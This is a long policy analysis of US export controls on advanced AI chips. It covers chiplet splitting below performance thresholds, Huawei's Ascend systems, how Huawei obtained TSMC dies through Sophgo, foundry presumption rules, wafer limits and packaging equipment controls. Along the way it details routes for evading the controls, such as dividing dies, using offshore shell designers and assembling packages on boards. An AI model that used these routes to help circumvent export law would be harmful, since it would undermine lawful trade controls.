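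Better scheduling can recover some of the loss. Huang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, designed a multi-die system for training language models that uses ordinary DDR5 memory in place of HBM. In their simulations, a new way of dividing the work ran about five times as fast as the method in Megatron, a widely used training program, and used less than a third of the energy. The simulations assume links that meet UCIe, an industry standard for connecting dies. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers have been slow to adopt UCIe, so the dies in a good accelerator still have to be designed together, and a buyer can't yet assemble one from whatever small dies are on the market.

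Heat and memory limit the finished package. Pal, Mallik and Gupta (2025), in *System-Technology Co-Optimization for Advanced Integration*, argue that designers have to consider power delivery, cooling and the cost of the whole system when choosing how to join dies. Ten small dies placed side by side are no harder to cool than one large die, since the same heat leaves through slightly more silicon. Memory is the harder problem. The H100 reads from five HBM stacks at a combined 3.35 terabytes per second, and ten dies with the same combined computing power need the same bandwidth. The buyer must obtain that memory separately, and it is subject to its own export controls.

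### Fast memory under a slow processor

A company that wants to stay within the limits may gain more from improving memory than from splitting its processors into chiplets. When a language model answers a question, the processor first reads the whole prompt, handling many words at once. Arithmetic speed limits this stage, called prefill. The processor then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Memory bandwidth limits this stage, called decoding, because the processor must read the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

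A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits occupies 70 gigabytes. Ordinary decoding reads all the parameters for each token. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 can do that 48 times a second, so it can give a single user at most 48 tokens a second. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits, has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second raises that ceiling to 57. The H20 is therefore better for decoding when few users share the chip, but the H100 is better when many do, because the processor can reuse each parameter it reads.

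In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched systematically for such designs. They identified which chip features the American limits constrain, varied the rest, and estimated how fast each permitted design would run a language model. Their optimised designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27% faster at decoding. The larger gain in decoding fits the explanation above, that the rules cap arithmetic but designers can still improve the parts of the chip that supply it with data. These estimates cover only running models, so they are weak evidence about training, where arithmetic and links between chips matter more.

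Ning and Wentzlaff conclude that regulators should add limits on architectural features. Chips with the same theoretical speed can differ widely in how fast they run a real model, and combining speed with well-chosen features made this spread up to 42.4 times narrower. Such limits could also replace the test of whether a maker markets a chip for data centres, since a regulator could define a gaming design that is inherently poor at AI. In his thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning adds that the present rules conflict with normal design practice. For example, architects try to keep dies small because silicon is expensive, but the density limit favours larger dies.

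For chiplets, the proposal has an advantage over TPP. Memory controllers and link circuits are already on a die before it is packaged, so an inspector could in principle apply a limit to them at the foundry. A die with a tenth of an H100's arithmetic capacity and enough link capacity to join nine others would look unusual. But it might also look like part of an ordinary server processor, since many of these now consist of linked dies. A limit loose enough to allow those processors would still give a patient designer some scope to combine permitted dies into a powerful chip.

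### Sixteen gaming cards to one H100

Some parts below the floor are already on sale in large numbers. The RTX 4060 gaming card has a TPP of about 970, so 16 or 17 of them match the arithmetic performance of one H100. Sixteen would draw about 1,840 watts by Nvidia's ratings, more than two and a half times as much as the H100. Their combined memory bandwidth, about 4.4 terabytes per second, is higher than the H100's.

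The weakness is in the connections. Each card exchanges data with the rest of the computer at about 16 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for an H100. In the usual method of pooling results, as Huang and colleagues set out, the time taken is:

T = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × S ÷ bandwidth

N is the number of processors and S is the amount of data they must combine. As N grows, the first part of the formula approaches 2, so adding processors reduces the arithmetic each one does, but not the time they take to exchange results. Sixteen gaming cards need about half a second to combine 4 gigabytes of results, while sixteen H100s need less than a fiftieth of a second.

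Half a second is tolerable if the cards rarely exchange results, which is possible when the whole model fits on each card. An RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 of these cards, or 200 H100s, just to hold it. The cards must then exchange intermediate results constantly, layer by layer. Clusters of gaming cards therefore suit small models and adapting existing ones, but are a bad way to train a large model.

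Buyers with few alternatives use parts below the thresholds anyway. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* cites an estimate by the Russian analysts TAdviser that Russia's market for AI accelerators was worth 62.7 billion rubles in 2025. The RTX 4060 was the most popular single model, and Nvidia cards reached the country through intermediaries at a premium. The figures cover sales but not how many buyers linked their cards together. It seems more likely that most bought a handful for modest work than that anyone built a substitute for a large cluster.

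### How far behind is an older factory?

If a Chinese foundry has to make the dies, the quality of its transistors matters as well as their number. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, asks how much an AI chip would lose at 12 nanometres compared with 3. The study sorts a program's operations into three kinds, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or waiting time holds them up, and then combines the gains:

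speed-up = 1 ÷ (r_bw ÷ s_bw + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l)

Each r is the share of the older chip's running time taken up by bandwidth, computing or latency, and each s is how many times faster the newer chip is in that category. For the move from 12 to 3 nanometres, the study estimates that 6.7 times as much computing fits in the same area and runs 2.165 times as fast, so s_c, the speedup for computing, is 14.5. It sets s_bw, the speedup for bandwidth, at 1, on the grounds that a 12-nanometre chip can use the same memory as a 3-nanometre one.

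With shares of 64% computing, 26% bandwidth and 10% latency, which the study treats as typical of language models, the speed-up is 2.9-fold. This is the largest gap in the study, compared with the eightfold gain conventionally expected from three generations. Most of the improvement in arithmetic is wasted because the chip still waits for memory. For a 7-nanometre factory, which is closer to China's position, the estimated gap to 3 nanometres is only 1.45-fold.

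The study tested its formula by predicting how much faster Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 would run six standard programs than the 12-nanometre V100. For the language model BERT, the formula predicted a 2.3-fold speedup, and the measured speedup was 2.1. The formula never underestimated the speedup, and its largest error was for a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 and the measured speedup was 1.2. These results are decent support for the formula but weaker support for the figure of 2.9, because the test covered one step between generations and used the two chips' actual memory bandwidths instead of assuming they were equal.

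The ceiling also depends on the 64% share, which the study calculated for a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to the H100. On the V100, a real 12-nanometre chip, the study measured a computing share of 72% for BERT and 80% for a speech-recognition model. Putting those shares into the same formula gives gaps of about 3.2 and 4.5. The broad point still holds, but 2.9 is better read as an estimate for one mix of work than as a maximum.

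*Defying Moore* also simulates a specialised 12-nanometre chip of 830 square millimetres. On average it ran the test programs 1.4 times as fast as an H100 for inference and 1.1 times as fast for training, although it was slower at training BERT. Nobody has built the chip, and the study leaves out communication between machines, high-precision arithmetic and most of the work of writing software that could compete with Nvidia's. It also assumes the chip uses HBM. Working multi-die hardware does exist at 12 nanometres. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes Occamy, an openly published processor with two dies, and a concept for a 7-nanometre processor with four. The parts that remain closed are mostly outside the logic design, including the factories' design kits and the circuits that drive signals off the die.

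The American rules still apply to chips made on an older, 12-nanometre process, because the US definition of an advanced logic chip covers processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. They also restrict chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories at that level. The simulated chip would have a TPP of 9,440 and a performance density of about 11, enough to make it a controlled product under 3A090.a. Its designer would need to split it into six parts to bring the TPP of each below 1,600.

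Some Chinese engineers hope to make up for older transistors by stacking memory directly on the logic. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, argued in November 2025 that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre memory could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre processors. The formula from *Defying Moore* gives a rough estimate of the gain from faster memory. On the study's mix of work, doubling a 12-nanometre chip's memory bandwidth makes it about 15% faster. Even unlimited bandwidth would make it only 35% faster, leaving it less than half as fast as the 3-nanometre design. The gain is larger for decoding, which spends nearly all its time reading memory, so doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles the speed.

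So the claim is plausible for running models but weak for training them. Stacking also puts the memory on top of the logic, which is the hottest part of the package. This type of memory loses its contents faster as it warms, which limits how hard the logic can be run.

### Huawei's answer is quantity

Huawei is making the largest effort to do without the best chips. Its deputy chairman, Eric Xu, told customers that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" and that the company's strategy is therefore to link more processors together. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives the performance of each planned generation of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, from which their TPPs can be calculated.

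| Processor | Year | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 780 at 16 bits | 12,500 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2,000 at 8 bits | 16,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 4,000 at 8 bits | 32,000 |

The 910C joins two dies in one package, each with a TPP of about 6,000. Any foundry outside China would need a licence to send Huawei such a die, and Huawei obtained many of them from TSMC through another company. The 910C therefore shows that Huawei can make multi-die packages in volume, but it is not evidence about dies below the floor. The newer 950 is weaker than the 910C by the American measure. The 960 will roughly match Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and the 970 will approach the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024.

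Huawei makes up the difference with systems it calls SuperPoDs, in which many processors share memory and work as one computer. The first holds up to 384 of its 910C processors. Xu announced a successor with 8,192 of the 950, in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. He said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor has about 8.5 times the computing power of a 950. Nvidia counts each die as a processor, so one of its two-die packages equals about seventeen 950s.

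Xu also said the larger system would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip one. It has 21 times as many processors, so the extra speed would come entirely from having more processors, each contributing about a fifth less than a 910C does.

Huawei has shown smaller systems than it planned. In July 2026 it exhibited a version with 1,024 processors, according to 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a machine of the same size, in 16 computing cabinets, for an October conference. Xu planned 15,488 processors for the 960, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the system Huawei presented in September has 4,096, with the same total computing power as the full 8,192-chip machine.

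Links on this scale determine how much of the theoretical speed a customer gets. Huawei's chairman at the time, Wang Tao, said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a cluster of ordinary servers. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports his claim, based on a simulation, that building a 100,000-processor cluster from 4,000-processor systems instead of eight-processor servers raises utilisation, the share of theoretical speed that goes into useful work, 2.75-fold. Another Huawei executive at the same event gave a smaller increase, from 20% to 35%, or 1.75-fold, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026). Both are company figures, and 35% utilisation still leaves about two-thirds of the theoretical speed unused.

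Joining many weaker chips also takes more electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system draws about 560 kilowatts. That is nearly four times as much as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell processors for about 1.7 times the arithmetic, or 2.3 times the power per operation. Some of that power goes to moving data. Huawei says new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts in its 4,096-chip system by replacing conventional optical modules. TechNode puts the number of modules replaced at 40,000, and 董 puts it at 48,000. Even if there are 48,000, each old module must draw more than 11 watts, or about 14 picojoules per bit. Sending a bit to another cabinet through these modules takes roughly fifty times as much energy as sending it to the next die in a package. A designer with small dies therefore has good reason to join as many as possible inside the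 package before linking anything outside it.

Where power is cheap, customers can accept these figures, and many have. TechNode reports that more than 1,000 of the 910C systems are in use, up from the 300 that Xu mentioned a year earlier. A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 processors, with the combined TPP of about 300,000 H100s. Production remains the bottleneck, and Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admits supply can't keep up with demand.

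Small foreign dies could relieve that shortage quickly. The full 8,192-chip system has a TPP of about 64 million, equal to the total for 40,000 dies just below the floor. A foundry using the H100's process, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, would need only about 55 wafers to make them. The buyer would then have to assemble the dies into 4,000 packages of ten and find 20,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, five for each package.

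## Can dies and wafers be controlled at the foundry?

Anyone who wants advanced dies has to order them from one of the very few foundries that can make them. The foundry also knows the manufacturing process, the size of each die and the number it has shipped to each customer, which a customs officer can't see. This makes the foundry look like a good place to control dies before anyone joins them, but in 2024 TSMC had all this information and still made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei.

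### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* adds that the die closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had once made.

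These shipments already required a licence, both because Huawei was on the Entity List and because each die exceeded the 4,800 limit by itself. TSMC evidently didn't establish what the die could do or who would receive it.

The BIS warning sign in force at the time may not have covered the 910B die, because it applied only above 50 billion transistors. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the die's area as 665 square millimetres. If its transistors were packed as tightly as those of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on the same class of process, it had about 44 billion, and a foundry employee who followed the guidance exactly could have let it through.

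Estimates of the number of dies are fairly close. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, and the analyst Lennart Heim about 3 million. Since the officials gave only a minimum, 2.9 million is a reasonable best estimate. On paper, the combined TPP of that many dies equals that of about 1.1 million H100s.

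The TSMC dies also lasted a long time. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The TSMC stock would have covered all of them even at two dies each. Huawei already had the dies when TechInsights opened the package, so an export control could no longer stop the transfer.

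### What a foundry has to presume

The foundry presumption of January 2025 was the main American response. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) concluded that foundries could no longer rely on a customer's description of a chip, and it wanted measures that someone other than the customer could verify. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out a transistor count with the company that packages the die.

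The presumption covers every logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or newer, and any other logic chip with non-planar transistors. A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship such a chip must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The second assumption removes the exemption for consumer products with a TPP below 4,800. Unless the foundry can overcome the presumption, it must treat even a television chip as an AI accelerator.

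In January 2025, a die that a foundry had to presume was an AI chip needed a licence for export to any country, because the foundry rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule and rescinded it in November 2026, but the foundry presumption survived. Such a die now needs a licence wherever an actual AI chip would, which includes China, several dozen other countries and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

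The 2025 rule also added a note about the presumption to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without the note, a weak die made in Taiwan might fall outside American jurisdiction. A foundry that must presume the die belongs in 3A090.a must now also presume that American export law covers it.

If a Chinese designer truthfully declares the divided H100's tenth-size dies and asks TSMC to send them to Shanghai, TSMC must treat each die as a controlled AI chip and apply for a licence, although the thresholds alone would not require one. This is because TSMC is not allowed to rely on the designer's word and will not see the finished package.

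### Three ways to overcome the presumption

A foundry can avoid the licence requirement if a designer the US government trusts states the chip's TPP and performance density, and those figures put the chip outside 3A090.a. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. It also created a category of authorised designers, which it has not individually vetted. These must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up mostly of American allies. They must not be located in China or another arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company based in one.

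An authorised designer has to give the foundry information about itself, and the foundry passes this to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it sold. The accompanying questionnaire covers, for example, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether the customer seems to be paying too much. BIS meant authorisation to be temporary. After a cut-off date, a designer would have to apply for approval, and its authorisation would lapse 180 days after it applied. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved that date from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global that this let designers in allied countries continue without worrying that their status would expire.

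Without such a statement, the foundry can package the die and count the transistors itself. The packaging must take place outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and the finished package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text published in January 2025 gives no separate figure for 2028.) The increases allow for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation.

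In the remaining case, an OSAT on a list of 24 approved companies packages the die and confirms the same count. Here the text does not repeat the condition that packaging take place outside China, so the safeguard is BIS's vetting of the company.

### Why the count covers the whole package

The foundry can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the greatest number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overstates the count, so a die that passes is safely under the limit. In borderline cases, the foundry can use standard software to estimate the count from the design file. With either method, it adds together the counts for every advanced logic die in the finished package.

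The test is useful against chiplets because the foundry adds up the transistors on all the dies in a package. If the limit applied to individual dies, a designer could get under it by dividing the H100's 80 billion transistors among three dies, far fewer than the ten needed to get under the TPP floor. With the package total, even ten dies still count as 80 billion transistors, and the extra circuits for communication between them raise the total.

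But transistors are only a rough guide to computing speed, as a comparison of some possible packages shows.

| Package | Transistors (billions) | TPP | Under 30 billion? | Status, if for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of an H100 | 8 | 1,583 | yes | outside 3A090.a and .b |
| Nvidia V100 | 21 | 2,000 | yes | outside 3A090.a and .b |
| 12-nanometre chip simulated in *Defying Moore* | about 21 | 9,440 | yes | 3A090.a |
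| Three-tenths of an H100 | 24 | 4,750 | yes | 3A090.a |
| Ten-tenths of an H100 | 80 | 15,832 | no | 3A090.a |

The figure for the simulated chip assumes the V100's transistor density. A package with three-tenths of an H100 also passes, although its TPP is nearly three times the floor and its performance density is more than three times the limit. It might fail at first under the simpler counting method, which gives 34 billion transistors for that area because TSMC's 5-nanometre-class process can fit roughly 140 million into a square millimetre. An estimate from the design file would then lower the count to 24 billion.

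BIS wrote that a chip under the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is fair for conventional designs, since a package a few billion transistors under the limit will not rival a current accelerator. It is less convincing for a specialised chip on an older process, which can devote most of its transistors to arithmetic. Being under the limit also doesn't change a chip's legal classification, so if the foundry knows from other evidence that the chip's TPP is 9,440, it still needs a licence.

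The presumption would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not vouch for its own design, and a die with about 44 billion transistors would have exceeded the transistor limit even if TSMC had packaged it. But the next buyer could set up a company outside China and order smaller dies.

### What changed in November 2026

Until November, designers that BIS had neither approved nor authorised could use the transistor count wherever they were based. For example, a Chinese company could have TSMC make and package a phone chip with 15 billion transistors and receive it without a licence. So could a new company in Malaysia whose real owner was Chinese. The 2026 rule closed both count-based options to designers in certain countries.

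The Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a low transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from dividing AI chips, much as chiplet designs do, into parts below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

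The combined effect of the 2025 and 2026 rules depends on where the designer is based.

| Designer | Can its own statement clear a chip? | Can a transistor count clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | yes | not needed |
| Taiwan or an allied country, without a parent in an arms-embargoed country | yes, while authorised | yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or the rest of groups D:1 and D:4 | only if BIS approves the designer | no, since 19 November 2026 |
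| China or another arms-embargoed country | no | no, since 19 November 2026 |
| Any other country | only if BIS approves the designer | yes |

A test of location is easier to apply than a test of ownership, because Chinese investors can use nominees to hide their ownership, but a foundry can usually find out whether a customer's office is in Kuala Lumpur. TSMC no longer has to work out who really owns a small Malaysian designer before it refuses to rely on the count. But honest designers in the five countries must now persuade BIS to approve them. A Chinese investor can also move to a country on none of the lists, although the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the licensing area.

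The change is far broader for Chinese designers. They cannot become approved or authorised, so neither a transistor count nor a statement from them will clear any chip made on a 16-nanometre or newer process. The foundry can apply for a licence, but under the January 2026 review policy BIS still applied a presumption of denial to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported three days after the rule took effect that TSMC had halted such deliveries, threatening supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. These processes are about ten years old, and most of the products made on them are unrelated to large AI models.

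Large chips can be harmless too. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than an H100, but its TPP is well under 1,600. Apple is an approved designer, so it can just state the figure. A Chinese company would need a licence for an identical chip, or for one a twentieth the size. Whether a Chinese designer's chip needs a licence now largely doesn't depend on its performance. This makes the rule effective against chiplets, because dividing a die no longer changes its treatment, but BIS gave up most of the precision that the thresholds were supposed to provide to achieve this.

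The rule may still change. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Would a limit on wafers work better?

A government could instead limit how much advanced silicon each customer buys. Dividing a processor into chiplets doesn't reduce the silicon it needs, so a limit on wafers or total die area would apply equally to one large die and ten small ones with the same total area. The foundry has the figures from its invoices. The January 2025 rule sets no such limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions none in its summary of the November changes. But the quarterly reports on authorised designers give BIS the quantities it would need to apply a limit to those designers.

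A limit of this kind could have exposed the Sophgo order. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so 2.9 million dies would have taken at least 36,000 wafers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry forum. At roughly $10,000 each, a commonly reported price for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, that is 50,000 wafers with 58 usable dies on each, which is consistent with the first estimate. The order was a tiny share of the roughly 13 million wafers TSMC ships a year, but it was enormous for a little-known designer.

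The difficulty is choosing a number. The table compares the Sophgo order with other quantities of silicon. The first two rows assume dies a tenth the size of an H100's, and the first three assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| What the customer makes | Wafers needed |
|---|---|
| A data centre at the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP | about 10 |
| The equivalent of Huawei's full 8,192-processor system | about 55 |
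| Ten million phone processors of 107 square millimetres | about 19,000 |
| The dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo | at least 36,000 |

No single wafer limit would both prevent a large AI cluster and spare ordinary consumer electronics. A limit of 50 wafers a year would be too low to supply even a modest phone maker. A limit of 20,000 would let a successful phone company operate, but a dishonest one could use 19,000 of those wafers to make dies with the combined TPP of about 1.4 million H100s.

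Quantity is more useful as a reason to ask questions. A foundry knows how large a customer's dies are and can compare the order with the products the customer is known to sell. A company that orders more than two million large server dies should be able to say which servers they are for. This check does not depend on TPP, so misstating a chip's speed would not defeat it. It is much less effective for an order of 55 wafers, which could be a trial run for almost any product.

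Per-customer limits also give buyers a reason to split their orders among several companies. Investors who control twenty designers could get 20,000 wafers under a limit of 1,000 per customer. To prevent this, a foundry would have to group companies by ownership, which Huawei's suppliers concealed.

A limit on the area of each die would be simpler, but it would miss small chiplets. A chiplet a tenth the size of an H100 would measure 81 square millimetres, less than the 107 of Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. A limit on the total die area in one package would work better, and it would also block redesigns that put a slow processor on a large die. A limit of 400 square millimetres, for example, would have ruled out Nvidia's H20. Since the foundry already calculates its first transistor count from area, such a limit would add little to the existing test for chips on the newest processes.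 On older processes it would be stricter. The 830-square-millimetre chip simulated in *Defying Moore* passes the transistor count but would fail the area limit, as would many large server processors and network chips.

### Statements a foundry cannot check

The foundry presumption still depends on the designer telling the truth. An approved or authorised designer can clear a die of any size by stating its TPP and density, and the rule does not require a transistor count. Suppose an authorised company in Taiwan orders a 665-square-millimetre die and claims a TPP of 1,500. That implies a density of about 2.3, against 6.0 for an A100 made on the same class of process. An attentive engineer would find that odd, but it would not prove that the customer was lying, because a network switch could have similar figures.

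BIS excluded companies based in arms-embargoed countries from giving these statements because they might come under "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". A company in an allied country can also be pressured or paid to do so. The questionnaire would catch a careless shell company, but it might have missed Sophgo, which was an established designer. After the 31 December deadline, BIS will examine more of the authorised designers itself as they apply for approval. This should help, at least against companies with a visible history of dealings with Huawei.

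An accurate statement can also leave the chiplet gap open. The designer states the performance of the chip the foundry ships, and for a loose die this can be the performance of the die alone. An authorised designer in Taiwan could truthfully declare a performance of 1,583, a tenth of an H100's, for each die, and the foundry could then deliver the dies. The presumption does not bind designers, so the designer could sell the dies on to a Chinese buyer without needing a licence on performance grounds.

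The designer's statement would be better if it covered the largest package the die is meant for. Designers know how large that package is because they have to build the links between dies into the layout. A false statement about the package would also be easier to expose, since anyone who opened a Chinese accelerator and found ten of the dies side by side would have the evidence.

### Ten small packages on one board

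The count covers only the transistors in a single package, whereas a chip's TPP for export purposes can include everything on its circuit board. A designer could split an H100 into ten packages of about 8 billion transistors each and have a Chinese company solder them onto one board. Each package would pass the count. Shipping the completed board to China would require a licence, but shipping the ten packages unassembled might not.

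Using separate packages would reduce performance considerably. Nvidia's Grace Hopper joins two separately packaged processors on one board with a link that, by the company's figures, carries 900 gigabytes per second and uses 1.3 picojoules per bit. At that energy per bit, the links between ten separate packages would draw about 400 watts, compared with 80 for the same traffic between ten dies inside one package. Current board-level links could not carry that much traffic anyway. The result would be closer to a small cluster than to a single H100. It could still be useful for running models, which needs less communication than training does.

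Since November, Chinese designers and those in the five added countries have not been able to use a count to clear the small packages, though designers elsewhere still can. A package-level count works only because one company sees all the dies together. BIS could extend the count to the board, but neither the foundry nor the packager normally knows what else a customer will solder next to its chip.

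### Dies made in China

The presumption has no practical effect on a Chinese foundry that makes dies for a Chinese customer. SMIC uses American equipment, so American law may cover its advanced chips, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could violate US export controls, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). But SMIC will not ask BIS for permission to supply Huawei. Only the separate controls on chipmaking equipment, materials and spare parts limit SMIC's output.

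SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, although it also has to make phone processors. SemiAnalysis describes its yield assumptions as conservative, but Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that SMIC still struggles with the yield of its 7-nanometre process. Smaller dies would improve yield, and no foundry rule can prevent SMIC from using them.

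Foreign dies still matter because Huawei can't yet use everything that SMIC might make. The research group Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production, even counting stockpiled and smuggled supplies, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When memory is scarce, the quality of the logic dies beside it matters more. A single package of ten small dies from TSMC's 5-nanometre-class process would do nearly twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950.

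## Can packaging services and memory be controlled instead?

A company with logic dies, whether from SMIC or abroad, still needs a packager to join them and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data quickly. Controls on packaging or HBM might work better than controls on foundries, because packaging turns separate dies into one accelerator and three companies make nearly all the world's HBM.

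### What a packager knows

US law adds up the TPPs of small dies only after a packager joins them. To do that, the packager's engineers need to know how many dies go into the package, where each goes, which contacts to connect, and how much power and heat to expect. A designer could tell a foundry that a die a tenth the size of an H100's is for a television, but it would be hard to convince a packager of that while asking it to place ten of those dies beside five stacks of HBM.

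A packager can't easily calculate a product's TPP, because the dies arrive finished and their speed isn't visible from the outside. Packagers often test the assembled product, but they run test programs that the customer supplies, which look for faults and may never measure peak speed. However, a packager can easily count the dies and memory stacks and measure the silicon area, which would be enough to expose a divided H100.

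Outside China, BIS already relies on what packagers know about a package, because the foundry presumption lets an approved OSAT confirm its transistor count. Control is harder when small dies go to China and a Chinese company joins them. That company knows as much about the package as one in Taiwan would, but has no reason to tell BIS. In that case, a control can work only by denying the packager inputs such as machines, software, know-how or memory.

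### Interposers, bridges and stacks

Packagers have three main ways to connect the dies in an accelerator. One is a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon, usually without transistors, that lies under all the dies and carries the wiring between them. The maker etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer, fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and prints layers of fine wiring on top. The packager attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks to this wiring with solder contacts about a fortieth of a millimetre across. The packager then removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the copper shows, cuts the wafer up, and mounts each piece on a larger organic carrier. TSMC packages the H100 this way.

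An interposer's wiring is finer than most package wiring but coarser than a chip's, so an old factory can make it. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes interposers and TSVs as a fast-growing market for factories with mature processes. This is a problem for the United States because its controls on Chinese chip factories mostly cover advanced processes, and China has a lot of mature capacity.

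A bridge is a much smaller piece of silicon that sits only under the edges where two dies meet, while cheaper organic material carries everything else. TSMC uses bridges in Nvidia's Blackwell packages, and Intel has its own version. Bridges save silicon, but the packager must position them very precisely in a carrier that bends as it heats up. The simplest bridges contain no TSVs.

In 3D stacking, one die sits directly on another, and TSVs in the lower die bring power and signals to the upper one. Hybrid bonding, the method that allows the most closely spaced connections, uses no solder. The packager polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat and presses together copper pads spaced less than ten micrometres apart. AMD's MI325X uses hybrid bonding to stack its computing dies on larger supporting dies. HBM is also a 3D stack, with eight or more memory dies on top of a base die, but its makers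 have mostly joined the layers with solder.

### Which machines need a licence

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, pointed out that no export control then covered the equipment for advanced packaging or HBM, and urged governments to restrict packaging equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted some of this equipment in December 2024. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, requires licences for two kinds of etching machine bound for China or another restricted destination.

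One kind etches the holes for TSVs. The control covers machines that are designed for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, remove more than seven micrometres of silicon a minute, and vary by less than 2% across the wafer. A typical interposer hole is about 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep, so it just meets the ratio, and a machine at the minimum speed would take about 14 minutes to etch it. BIS believes the ratio separates advanced packaging from older products. The speed and uniformity limits match what a factory needs for volume production, so a laboratory could still make a few interposers with a slower machine.

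The other kind removes silicon from the back of the wafer to reveal the copper. It needs a licence if it can correct for the uneven thickness that grinding leaves behind.

These controls are looser than the ones on AI chips. BIS reviews license applications for the hole-etching machines case by case, unless a stricter rule applies to the buyer. The packaging entries also leave out the machines that grind wafers and those that place and bond dies. Many of these machines come from non-US companies, such as Disco in Japan and Besi in the Netherlands.

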